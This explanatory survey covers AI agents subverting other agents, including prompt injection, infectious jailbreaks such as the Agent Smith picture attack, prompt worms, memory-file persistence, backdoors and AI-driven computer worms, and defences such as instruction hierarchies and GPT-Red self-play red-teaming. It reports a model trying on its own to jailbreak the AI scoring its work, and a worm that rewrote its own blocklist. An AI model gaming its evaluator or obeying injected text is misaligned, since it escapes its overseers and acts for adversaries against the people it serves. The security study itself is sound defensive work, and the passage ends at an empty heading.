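# How adversarial AI could subvert aligned AI agents: infectious jailbreaks, prompt worms and AI-to-AI persuasion

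## What it means for one AI agent to subvert another

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, files or a terminal, to act over many steps. Organisations increasingly run several agents together. For example, one may write software while another reviews it, and each reads the other's output. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, automated oversight and AI safety research among the current uses of such groups.

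An agent works for its principals, the people or organisations whose instructions it should follow. Subverting it means getting it to act for an adversary instead, by any method. The adversary used to be a person typing at a chatbot, but it can now be another agent. That agent may have goals its makers never intended, work for a criminal, or have been subverted itself. A subverted agent can subvert others, which is why the subject borrows so much of its vocabulary from epidemiology.

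### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text it takes in is called its context, and includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier messages and whatever the agent has fetched. The agent works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as opening a file, then the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to write its next action. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the danger lies in this loop, because any untrusted material that enters the context can divert the agent into actions that an adversary has chosen.

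*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists the other parts of an agent: a planning module, a memory that outlasts the conversation, tools, and an interface through which agents delegate work and report back. A message from another agent enters the context as more text, just as a web page does.

In principle, these sources rank in order of authority: the developer, the operator (the business that deploys the agent), the user, and finally the environment, which is anything the agent encounters while working. Chu argues that most agents in practice treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy, although it ranks lowest. A colleague agent does not fit neatly into this order. Chu makes the trust it receives depend on its role, which is sensible but leaves a good deal undecided. For example, a reviewing agent has to take the coding agent's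 account of a change fairly seriously to do its job.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Older technologies had a version of this problem and solved it. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) recounts how a redesign in the 1980s finally fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the network by whistling into the phone. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Parameterised queries solved this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the user's text as an instruction.

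Language models have no equivalent fix, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model uses all its text the same way, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that operation separates instructions from documents. For example, a candidate might hide an instruction to approve their CV in the CV itself, and a recruiter's scoring system may comply. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He concludes that designers can lower the risk and limit the damage but may never remove the flaw.

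Developers try to mark the boundary by labeling each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and by training the model to give each label its due weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent these labels internally. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages that differed only in their label, so the probes could learn only the label's effect. Then they took an ordinary conversation about gardening, stripped its labels and marked all of it as user text. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning at 85 percent and as user text at only 2 percent, which showed that style had overridden the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where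 this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

The gardening test used one small open model, and the attacks ran against models from 2025. Training also helps somewhat. In one of Ye and colleagues' agent tests, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against every model but one. They attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns, which let a model recognise a familiar trick while still misjudging who is speaking. If they are right, low success rates for known attacks give little assurance about new ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. These limits matter more when the sender is itself a language model, because it can easily imitate almost any style.

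### One note to a code reviewer

Suppose a company has an agent that reviews code. Another agent changes the colour of a button and asks the reviewer to approve the change. Company policy requires a passing test for every change, and this one has none.

The colleague may simply argue in the note that the change affects only a colour, that a test would reveal little, and that the designers want it by noon. If the reviewer weighs these reasons and approves, this is persuasion, which Smith and colleagues define as supplying information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, so that it comes to prefer the requested action. This involves no technical attack, and quite possibly no wrongdoing. If the colleague falsely claims that a test exists and passed, that is deception, which works by giving the target false premises. If the colleague threatens to cut off a tool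 that the reviewer needs, that is coercion. Smith and colleagues test all of these in a similar setting, where the submitted code has a security flaw and the reviewer has a written policy to apply.

Now suppose the note contains a line, made to look like a rule from the code's owner, saying that colour changes need no test. The reviewer follows it without weighing it against anything else, as if its principal had given the order. This is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions placed in material it reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which a third party plants the instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will later retrieve. In the direct form, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the system's own user and types instructions that override the developer's. Injection between agents is usually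 indirect, but the distinction is less clear when one agent gives another a task and so takes the user's place.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. If the change secretly copied customers' passwords instead of recolouring a button, the reviewer should refuse to help anyone with it, including its own principals. A jailbreak is wording that gets its help anyway. An injection, by contrast, gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them, though one message can do both.

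Writers use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" differently. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and criticised an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* for classifying jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, a category that also includes direct prompt injection.

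Both jailbreaks and injections can spread from one agent to another. An infectious jailbreak is one that a compromised agent passes on to the agents it interacts with. A prompt worm is an injection that makes each agent copy it into output that other agents will read. The false rule would be a worm if the reviewer's approval also passed it to whichever agent publishes the code. Greshake and colleagues foresaw prompt worms in 2023 for email assistants, which both read and send messages, and *AgentWorm* (2026) has since demonstrated one on a working agent platform.

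These distinctions matter mostly for defence. A filter that looks for commands inside a note might catch the false rule about colours, but it would miss a list of true reasons because the list contains no commands. But the categories overlap. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes injection as social engineering aimed at an AI, comparable to phishing emails. Smith and colleagues regard jailbreaking as another form of influence between agents, though they don't test it.

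### What survives a cleared context

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) observes that an injection typically lasts one session if the agent has no persistent memory. Starting a new session for such a reviewer clears the note about the button from its context, which ends the note's influence.

Memory files can make subversion last beyond a single session. Coding agents keep standing notes in plain text files, which they load at the start of each session and can also edit. *Bad Memory* (2026) lists the main ones as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and SOUL.md for OpenClaw. In the set-up that *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes, the software adds the memory file to the system prompt, so whatever the agent wrote there returns as a standing instruction. Text from another agent's note, which had little authority when it arrived, can therefore have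 the highest authority in a later session. The same software runs the agent every thirty minutes to carry out tasks listed in a second file, so a planted task can run while the user is away.

Memory systems lose some of what they hold when they shorten, summarise and rank it. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that this does not reliably remove malicious instructions, and the agent can still look useful at its normal work. According to Chu, these attacks are also hard to investigate because planting an instruction looks like a normal write to memory, using it later looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. Chu's survey of 116 papers, which runs to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that cross sessions. *Bad Memory* and *After the Attacker Leaves* have begun to fill that gap.

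A compromise can also persist in an agent's configuration files, which control how it runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes this from poisoned memory because a changed setting affects every later operation. In one published flaw, a single project setting could route all of an agent's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's server.

Subversion lasts longest when it is built into the model itself. An attacker who slips examples into the training data can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen word or phrase. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Clearing an agent's context or deleting its files doesn't remove the backdoor, and every copy of the model has it.

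### Rates of spread

How far a compromise spreads depends on how easily agents pass it on and how quickly they recover. The transmission rate is the chance that a compromised agent compromises another agent in a single interaction. The recovery rate is the chance that a compromised agent returns to normal in a single time step of the model. These rates and the number of contacts each agent has determine the reproduction number, which is the average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises before it recovers. If the reproduction number is below one, the outbreak dies out.

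Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a compromised reviewer exchanges messages with ten agents an hour and one exchange in fifty passes the compromise on. The reviewer then compromises one agent every five hours. If operators restore compromised agents after two hours on average, the reproduction number (the average number of agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise) is 0.4, and the outbreak fades. If they take ten hours, the same attack has a reproduction number of 2, and the outbreak grows until it starts to run out of agents to compromise. Persistence matters because an agent that is reset but keeps a poisoned memory file will read the file and be compromised again.

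### Worms that attack computers

The word "worm" also refers to malicious software that uses an AI to break into computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a prompt worm by the role of the language model. In a prompt worm, the model is the target, or the medium through which the text spreads. AI-driven malware uses the model to study a machine, look for a weakness and work out how to exploit it, and the machine under attack need not run any AI.

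Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published results from a prototype of this second kind in June 2026. In fifteen seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the prototype gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62 percent of the network, through as many as seven generations of copies. It exploited three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training had ended. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* adds that the worm found a list of blocked addresses in its own code and rewrote it unprompted. However, every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, so the results are weak evidence of how the worm would perform on a well-defended network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise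 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation, which seems fair because the researchers deliberately left stealth out.

The two threats can overlap, because malware that controls an agent's machine can edit the agent's memory and configuration files without persuading the agent of anything.

### A mixed population

The population contains many defender agents, which act for their human principals and help protect systems or check other AIs, and some adversarial agents, which work against those principals. Both kinds share email, code repositories, message boards and common files. Defenders cannot protect themselves by refusing to read what other agents write, because such reading is most of a reviewer's or monitor's job. Each successful subversion removes a defender and adds an adversary, which may keep its old permissions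 and the trust of other agents. Chu describes how one compromised agent in a company's pipeline could use that trust to bring down the whole network of agents around it.

People disagree about what would happen to a population of AI agents that can subvert one another. Some expect compromise to spread faster than anyone can stop it, because agents exchange messages constantly and copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. Others think defenders have the lasting advantage, because they can patch models, replace agents and cut communication channels, while an attacker has to keep finding attacks that still work. A third group thinks capable agents will join an adversarial effort because other agents give them reasons, pressure them or appeal to their loyalty as peers, which would make infection the wrong analogy.

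## The view that compromise spreads faster than it can be stopped

The most pessimistic of the three views is that compromised agents multiply exponentially when the reproduction number is above one, and defenders may notice too late to do much about it. Gu, Zheng and colleagues introduced the idea in *Agent Smith* (2024), using simulated populations of up to a million agents, and wrote that the spread "appears to be unstoppable".

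Two long overviews discussed this view in 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with 44 authors, warns that cascading security failures "can be hard to mitigate or recover from" because it is difficult to locate a faulty part among many interacting ones. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls such cascades "notoriously difficult to contain or remediate" and describes malicious behaviour spreading through groups of cooperating agents "with alarming speed and stealth". The overviews share at least four authors and cite several of the same experiments, including Agent Smith, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

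None of these writers claims that an outbreak would be impossible to stop. Gu and colleagues give a condition under which it would die out. Hammond and colleagues allow that systems of many agents might be more robust than single agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible, many of which have not yet been widely observed. The stronger claim, that compromise will spread faster than any response can stop it, depends on how easily agents infect one another and how slowly they recover.

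There are reasons to expect AI agents to do badly on both counts. According to Hammond and colleagues, networks of agents will be larger than human ones because software is easy to copy, faster because agents read and act quickly, and denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with almost any other. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so testing them one at a time can miss the danger. They cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it. The crash is a precedent for the speed of such failures but not for infection, because no trading program turned another against its owner.

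### The Agent Smith experiment

Gu and colleagues built their agents on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that takes in both pictures and text. Each agent had an invented character, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten pictures. In every round, the software randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner wrote a short plan, and a retrieval program called CLIP chose the picture in the questioner's album that best matched it. The questioner sent the answerer this picture with a question about it, and the answerer replied. Both agents recorded the conversation, but only the answerer added the picture to its album, replacing the oldest one.

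The researchers then altered one picture, either slightly throughout or only in a thin border, so that people would be unlikely to notice. They adjusted it so that CLIP would choose it whatever the plan was, and so that both a questioner and an answerer looking at it would produce a particular harmful sentence. They placed it in one agent's album and did nothing more. The picture spread from album to album through the agents' normal chats because CLIP kept choosing it.

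Unlike the targets of a prompt worm, these models did not have to copy anything themselves, because the surrounding software passed on an exact copy of the picture every time. This made transmission very reliable, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to agents that communicate in text.

The harm was also limited to text. The researchers took their target sentences from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful text, and left out the few that LLaVA-1.5 would comply with anyway (28 of 574 for the smaller version). An agent counted as infected only if it produced the target sentence exactly. In one variant, the target was a command software could execute, and nearly all the agents produced it within 24 rounds, but the function it called was a harmless placeholder.

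For comparison, the researchers tried three attacks that were not infectious in this way. Neither a picture with written instructions on it nor a text prompt urging agents to spread harmful content infected any agents. The third attack used an ordinary jailbreak on one new agent per round, which at best reaches 32 of 256 agents, or one in eight, after 32 rounds.

The infectious picture was far more effective. When one agent in a population of 256 was infected at the start, 14 percent of agents were producing the harmful sentence in round 8, 91 percent in round 16 and 99 percent in round 24. When the researchers encouraged the agents to play their characters, which made the conversations longer and more varied, the figures for the same rounds were 10, 81 and 98 percent.

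They then scaled the population up to 2<sup>20</sup> agents, just over a million, and 96 percent were producing the sentence by round 22. The researchers started this run with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time, although the paper's opening figure describes it as starting from one agent. Even so, 32 rounds took eight high-end graphics processors nearly a month, which limited the researchers to testing one target sentence. They showed spread from a single agent only in populations of 256 and 1,024. The shortcut probably matters little, because their equation implies that starting from one agent would have added about 14 rounds under ideal conditions.

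The age of the models matters more. The experiment used LLaVA-1.5, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and InstructBLIP, a similar model also from 2023. Both are far weaker than the models that run agents in late 2026, and their only task was to chat about pictures in their albums. Researchers have since tested self-replicating text on more recent agents. Agent Smith's lasting contribution is its account of how fast an attack would spread if it worked.

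### The spread equation

Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture, β the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. A population of N agents has N/2 chats in each round. A chat creates a new carrier if three things happen: the questioner carries the picture (probability c), the answerer does not (probability 1 − c), and the picture gets across (probability β). The expected number of new carriers per round is therefore N/2 × βc(1 − c). Dividing by N gives the increase in the infected share, and subtracting γc, the share that recovers, gives the equation in the paper:

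dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The factor of one half arises because the picture passes only from questioner to answerer, and an agent is the questioner in only half of its chats.

At the start of an outbreak almost every agent is healthy, so 1 − c is close to 1 and the infected share grows at a rate of β/2 − γ per round, which is positive only if β is greater than 2γ. The reproduction number gives the same threshold. A carrier infects about β/2 agents per round and stays infected for about 1/γ rounds, so it infects about β/(2γ) agents in all, and the outbreak grows only if this number exceeds one.

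As the infection spreads, carriers increasingly meet agents that already have the picture. Growth stops when agents recover as fast as others are infected, which happens at an infected share of 1 − 2γ/β.

Suppose that β is 0.8, γ is 0.1 and one agent in a million carries the picture. Gu and colleagues use these two rates to illustrate their equation but did not measure them on real agents. The number of carriers grows at a rate of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per round, so it doubles about every 2.3 rounds. The reproduction number is 4, and the share of agents carrying the picture levels off at 75 percent. It reaches half of that level, 37.5 percent, after about 45 rounds.

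| Round | Infected agents (of one million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 20 | about 400 | 0.04% |
| 30 | about 8,000 | 0.8% |
| 40 | about 134,000 | 13% |
| 50 | about 610,000 | 61% |
| 60 | about 742,000 | 74% |

A defender who checked a hundred agents at random during the first 30 rounds would probably find none infected, but by round 50 most of the population is infected. This is the best argument for the pessimistic view, because defenders are least likely to notice an outbreak early on, when it would be easiest to stop.

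To stop the outbreak, transmission would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 or recovery would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.4, a fourfold change in either case. If transmission were only halved, half the population would still end up infected, but the outbreak would spread more slowly, taking about 131 rounds to reach a quarter of the population.

A round is one chat per agent, so 45 rounds take 45 minutes if agents chat once a minute and more than six weeks if they chat once a day. Whether people could respond in time therefore depends as much on how often agents communicate as on β and γ.

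The equation also treats growth as continuous. Calculating the same example one round at a time, as the paper does before simplifying, gives about 51 rounds instead of 45. The equation's results are averages, which are unreliable when only one agent is infected. At these rates, a lone infected agent would recover before starting a lasting outbreak about a quarter of the time, although an attacker could try again.

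### Where the equation could mislead

With perfect transmission and no recovery, the equation predicts that 18, 92 and almost 100 percent of a population of 256 would be infected at rounds 8, 16 and 24. In the simulation, the figures were 14, 91 and 99 percent. The equation describes the simulation well, but the simulation was built on the same assumptions.

One assumption is random mixing, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Most real agents work in teams. A company's accounting agent may exchange messages with the same five agents all day, and once it has infected them, further messages to them infect no new agents. Boundaries between teams and companies should therefore slow an outbreak, and some would stop it. But while a questioner in Agent Smith reaches one partner per round, an agent that edits a widely shared file could reach hundreds at once. Hammond and colleagues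 warn that a few heavily connected parts of a network can become far more important than the rest. So random mixing could make the estimate too high or too low, depending on which agents read each other's messages and files.

The equation also holds both rates constant, which can make its predictions wrong. An agent recovers when newer pictures push the infectious one out of its album. In one test, Gu and colleagues cut the album to two pictures. An agent receives a picture about every second round, so two clean pictures would clear the album in about four rounds, a recovery rate of roughly 0.25. At that rate, the equation would limit the infected share to 50 percent even with perfect transmission, but the measured share passed 90 percent after about 23 rounds. By then, most of the incoming pictures were probably also infectious, so agents were reinfected as fast as their albums turned over.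 A defence that relies on agents forgetting would therefore become weaker as the infection spread.

An attack could also weaken as it spreads. The picture stayed identical as it passed between agents, but agents often summarise or rephrase text before passing it on. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96 percent at the start to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The researchers meant this as a warning about how errors spread, but it also suggests that malicious text could lose its effect after several rewrites, unless it gets each agent to copy it exactly.

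When the researchers narrowed the altered border, a few pictures kept passing between albums while fewer and fewer agents produced the exact target sentence. Many agents that missed the exact wording still wrote something similar, so the strict test undercounted the harm. Even so, counting the agents that misbehave can miss many that carry the infection.

Finally, neither the equation nor the simulation includes anyone who notices the outbreak, isolates an agent or changes the software. Real defenders could change both rates during an outbreak, and to stop it they would have to reach β ≤ 2γ. Gu and colleagues present this condition as a test for any proposed defence, but they did not have a practical defence that passed. They tried randomly flipping, resizing and compressing pictures as agents received them, which can disrupt this kind of attack. When they designed the attack picture to withstand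 these changes, it still infected about 90 percent of agents.

People who hold this view doubt that defenders could respond well, because restoring an agent requires knowing that it is compromised. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that failures in a large system can go unnoticed and that an attacker can make an innocent agent look responsible. They also cite experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary-looking text while equally capable models monitored them.

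Chu's survey adds some evidence that defences are lagging. It sorts attacks into 28 categories by the part of the system they target and how long they take to unfold. Seven categories had no published defence, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of those seven. These counts come from a single coder and leave out defences that companies use without publishing, so the real gap may be smaller.

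### A fixed cost for the whole population

An attacker who jailbreaks agents one at a time has to attack each of them separately, and keep attacking as they recover. If one agent in ten recovers each round, an attacker who turns one agent per round will never hold more than about ten at once. An infectious attack takes the same effort from the attacker whether the population is a hundred or a million, because the compromised agents spread it to the others. The time it takes grows only with the logarithm of the population. In the example above, going from a million agents to a billion would add about 23 rounds.

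Gu and colleagues needed a month of processor time to run the agents in their experiment. In a real outbreak, the organisations that own the agents, rather than the attacker, would pay for that computing.

An attacker might spend months on an attack that can spread to a million agents, even though the same effort would make no sense against one. But that effort is worthwhile only while the attack keeps working. Once defenders block it everywhere, the attacker has to develop a new one, so the total effort required depends on how quickly defenders can block each attack.

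An outbreak might not need an outside attacker. Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 120 invented documents describing how prompt injections can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When they told it that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to jailbreak the scorer in 4 percent of cases, although nobody had suggested this. It never tried when told that people would do the scoring. This was a small model that had just been trained on descriptions of the technique, and its attacks did not spread, so the rate means little for current agents. But the experiment shows that a model can attack the AI checking its work simply because that helps it do well at its task.

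### Identical copies share every weakness

The equation uses the same β for every agent. This is reasonable if all the agents run on the same model, since an input that works on one copy should work on the others in similar circumstances. Copies of a model differ only in their instructions, memory and tools, whereas people who receive the same phishing email differ in experience, mood and suspicion.

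Hammond and colleagues expect agents to remain this similar. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a small number of models will probably power most agents. Even rival models may share weaknesses, because their training data overlaps and some are trained on text that other models wrote. But they also note a trend in the other direction, as newer developers had recently produced competitive models at lower cost.

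Using several models would slow an outbreak but might not stop it. Suppose that half the agents in the earlier example ran on a second model that was immune to the attack. Half of the carriers' chats would then be with immune agents, and growth would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 per round. The attack would still eventually infect half of the vulnerable agents, or a quarter of the population. Diversity alone would stop the outbreak only if three quarters of the agents were immune.

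An attacker can also target more than one model with the same attack. Gu and colleagues tested a population in which half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP. They adjusted the picture to work against both models, and it infected almost all the agents of each kind.

That result is weaker evidence against diversity than it first appears. The agents differed in the model that produced the harmful sentence, but they all used CLIP to choose pictures from the album, and that choice controlled whether the picture passed to a new agent. The test also included only two models, and the attacker had full access to both. A fairer test would vary the retrieval program too and include some models that the attacker had never seen.

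An organisation could buy agents from several suppliers and still have a single point of failure. If all the agents use the same memory software or the same program for choosing which documents to read, an attack on that component could spread between them.

### Practising on a copy of the target

Attackers usually risk discovery when they test an attack on a live target. With language models, they can often run a copy of the target privately and fail as many times as they like. Gu and colleagues first ran 64 agents privately for 32 rounds without any attack and collected 1,024 records of normal conversations. They adjusted the attack picture using half of these records and tested it on the other half. They then released it into new populations of agents, with characters and albums they had not used to develop it.

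A picture developed by rehearsing the attack on 64 agents also worked on a million. It worked on agents that remembered up to 15 past exchanges, although those in the rehearsal remembered only three. Using more records from the rehearsal to develop the picture generally made the attack stronger, but it still infected a large share of agents with far fewer records.

An attacker can test an approach on many copies of the target model and keep the version that works. Human recruitment has no close parallel, because even a spy who has studied a target for years cannot rehearse on duplicates of that person. An adversarial agent may have an even easier time if it runs on the same model as its targets, because it can then practise on copies of itself.

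But the rehearsal in Agent Smith unusually favoured the attacker. The researchers needed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to calculate how each small change to the picture would affect the output. Anyone can download LLaVA-1.5's weights, but many leading companies keep theirs private. The practice agents also had the same standing instructions, album format and retrieval program as the real ones. An attacker guessing at a company's set-up would probably get a lower transmission rate, and in the earlier example a fourfold drop would be enough to end the outbreak.

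Attackers can still practice to some degree when a model's weights are private. They can query a commercial model repeatedly, or develop an attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the private one. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures designed on open models also misled Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Those pictures only had to fool one system once, whereas an infectious attack has to work on one agent after another, each with a different context.

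## The view that defenders hold the lasting advantage

The more optimistic view is that attacks on AI agents will keep appearing but will not spread far, because the companies that build the models can find and fix weaknesses faster than outsiders can exploit them. OpenAI comes closest to this view. Its post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about an agent that operates a web browser, describes a plan to "stay ahead of external attackers" by finding attacks first and shipping fixes quickly. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) quotes the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, making a similar point.

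Some independent writers partly share this view. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, still considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Willison (2026) also credits the laboratories' training with making attacks much harder.

None of them expects prompt injection to disappear. In its post on Atlas, OpenAI calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The argument for a lasting defensive advantage therefore has to hold even if models sometimes fail.

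### Why imperfect models might be enough

To stop an outbreak, defenders only have to push the reproduction number below one. In the earlier example, a transmission rate of 0.2 was low enough, so agents could still fall for one attack in five. The target is stricter for agents with many contacts. If a compromised agent writes to 100 different agents before anyone restores it, the attack has to fail more than 99 percent of the time.

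Defenders also control the model's weights. A company has to train each employee to resist phishing, but if it runs its own model, it can fix a weakness that all copies share by replacing them with a better version. In December 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of its Atlas browser agent against recently discovered attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. This argument is much weaker for models with public weights, because the developer cannot update copies that other people have downloaded.

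A developer can also attack its own model with better access than an outsider has. For Atlas, OpenAI built an attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to score higher. The attacker drafts an injection, sends it to a simulator that returns the browser agent's full predicted reasoning and actions, then revises the draft and tries again. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, and OpenAI says this gives its internal attacker an "asymmetric advantage". The company can also use far more computing power for the search than most attackers could.

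In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked Atlas's agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used this attack to improve Atlas's defences.

Attacks like this become training data, and so can attacks that OpenAI sees outsiders use. An attacker who uses a new method widely therefore risks making it ineffective. This risk is probably greatest for an infectious attack, which leaves a copy of itself with every agent it reaches.

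### Training models to rank instructions

Developers were training models to resist injections before they built attackers like these. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training a model to give priority to sources with more authority, and tested this on GPT-3.5 with three ranks of authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five ranks and finds that the extra ranks create a trade-off between generality and specialisation.

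Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's current version, which has four ranks: system (the model's maker), developer (whoever builds an application on it), user and tool. Let B<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses, and C<sub>i</sub> the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting down from the system. The model should then apply this rule at each rank:

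B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if any response satisfies both; otherwise B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub>

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranking one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't satisfy both, so it ignores the user's request.

Taken literally, the rule leaves a gap that prompt worms could exploit. An instruction in a web page to add a sentence to the agent's report may not contradict any higher-priority instruction, so the rule would allow the agent to follow it. Developers therefore also have to train models to treat instructions in tool results with suspicion.

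Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as including the word "kiwi" in a reply. A second model without safety guardrails wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It could test several drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini before choosing one. GPT-5-Mini could have scored well on some tasks by refusing anything that mentioned a password, so the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as failure.

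Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, so their attacks still succeeded about 12 percent of the time. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent.

The ranking also depends on the surrounding software to label each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. If an attacker's note reaches the system prompt through a memory file, better training could therefore make the agent more likely to obey it.

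A message from another agent gets the lowest priority if the software delivers it as a tool result, but a higher priority if it arrives as a user's request.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt so far to use a developer's advantages to make a model more robust. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to do red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind.

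OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as a web page banner, an email body or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, while the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

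The defenders' score included task completion because a model can resist injection by doing less. An email assistant that ignores every email, for example, is immune to malicious ones but can't do its job. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, which it later trained on GPT-Red's attacks, kept its normal capabilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. The company doesn't name the earlier model in its post. The Hacker News identifies it as GPT-5.5, but VentureBeat dates that model's safety report to 23 April, only about two months before GPT-5.6's, so the identification is doubtful.

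Sol also failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. One family of attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on Sol. That is a large improvement, but some of these attacks may still succeed even though OpenAI knew of the method and had trained against it.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, using a replica of a public contest whose original results appear in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, while the human red-teamers did so in 13 percent. These percentages depend on how many attempts each side made, which OpenAI doesn't state. If the human figure comes from the original contest, it may also be low because GPT-5.1 was added late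 and received fewer attacks than the other models.

After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red then attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This supports the pessimists' point about rehearsing on a copy of the target. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so that attackers cannot use it.

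All these figures come from OpenAI itself, and the 0.05 percent is for attacks by GPT-Red, whose injections OpenAI also used in training. The model had therefore already seen GPT-Red's methods, though the test scenarios were new. The figure also covers only attacks delivered directly to the model in chat. In August OpenAI published results for indirect injections, the usual kind between agents. These succeeded against Sol 3.77 percent of the time, about 75 times as often as the direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

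### How often injections succeed on current agents

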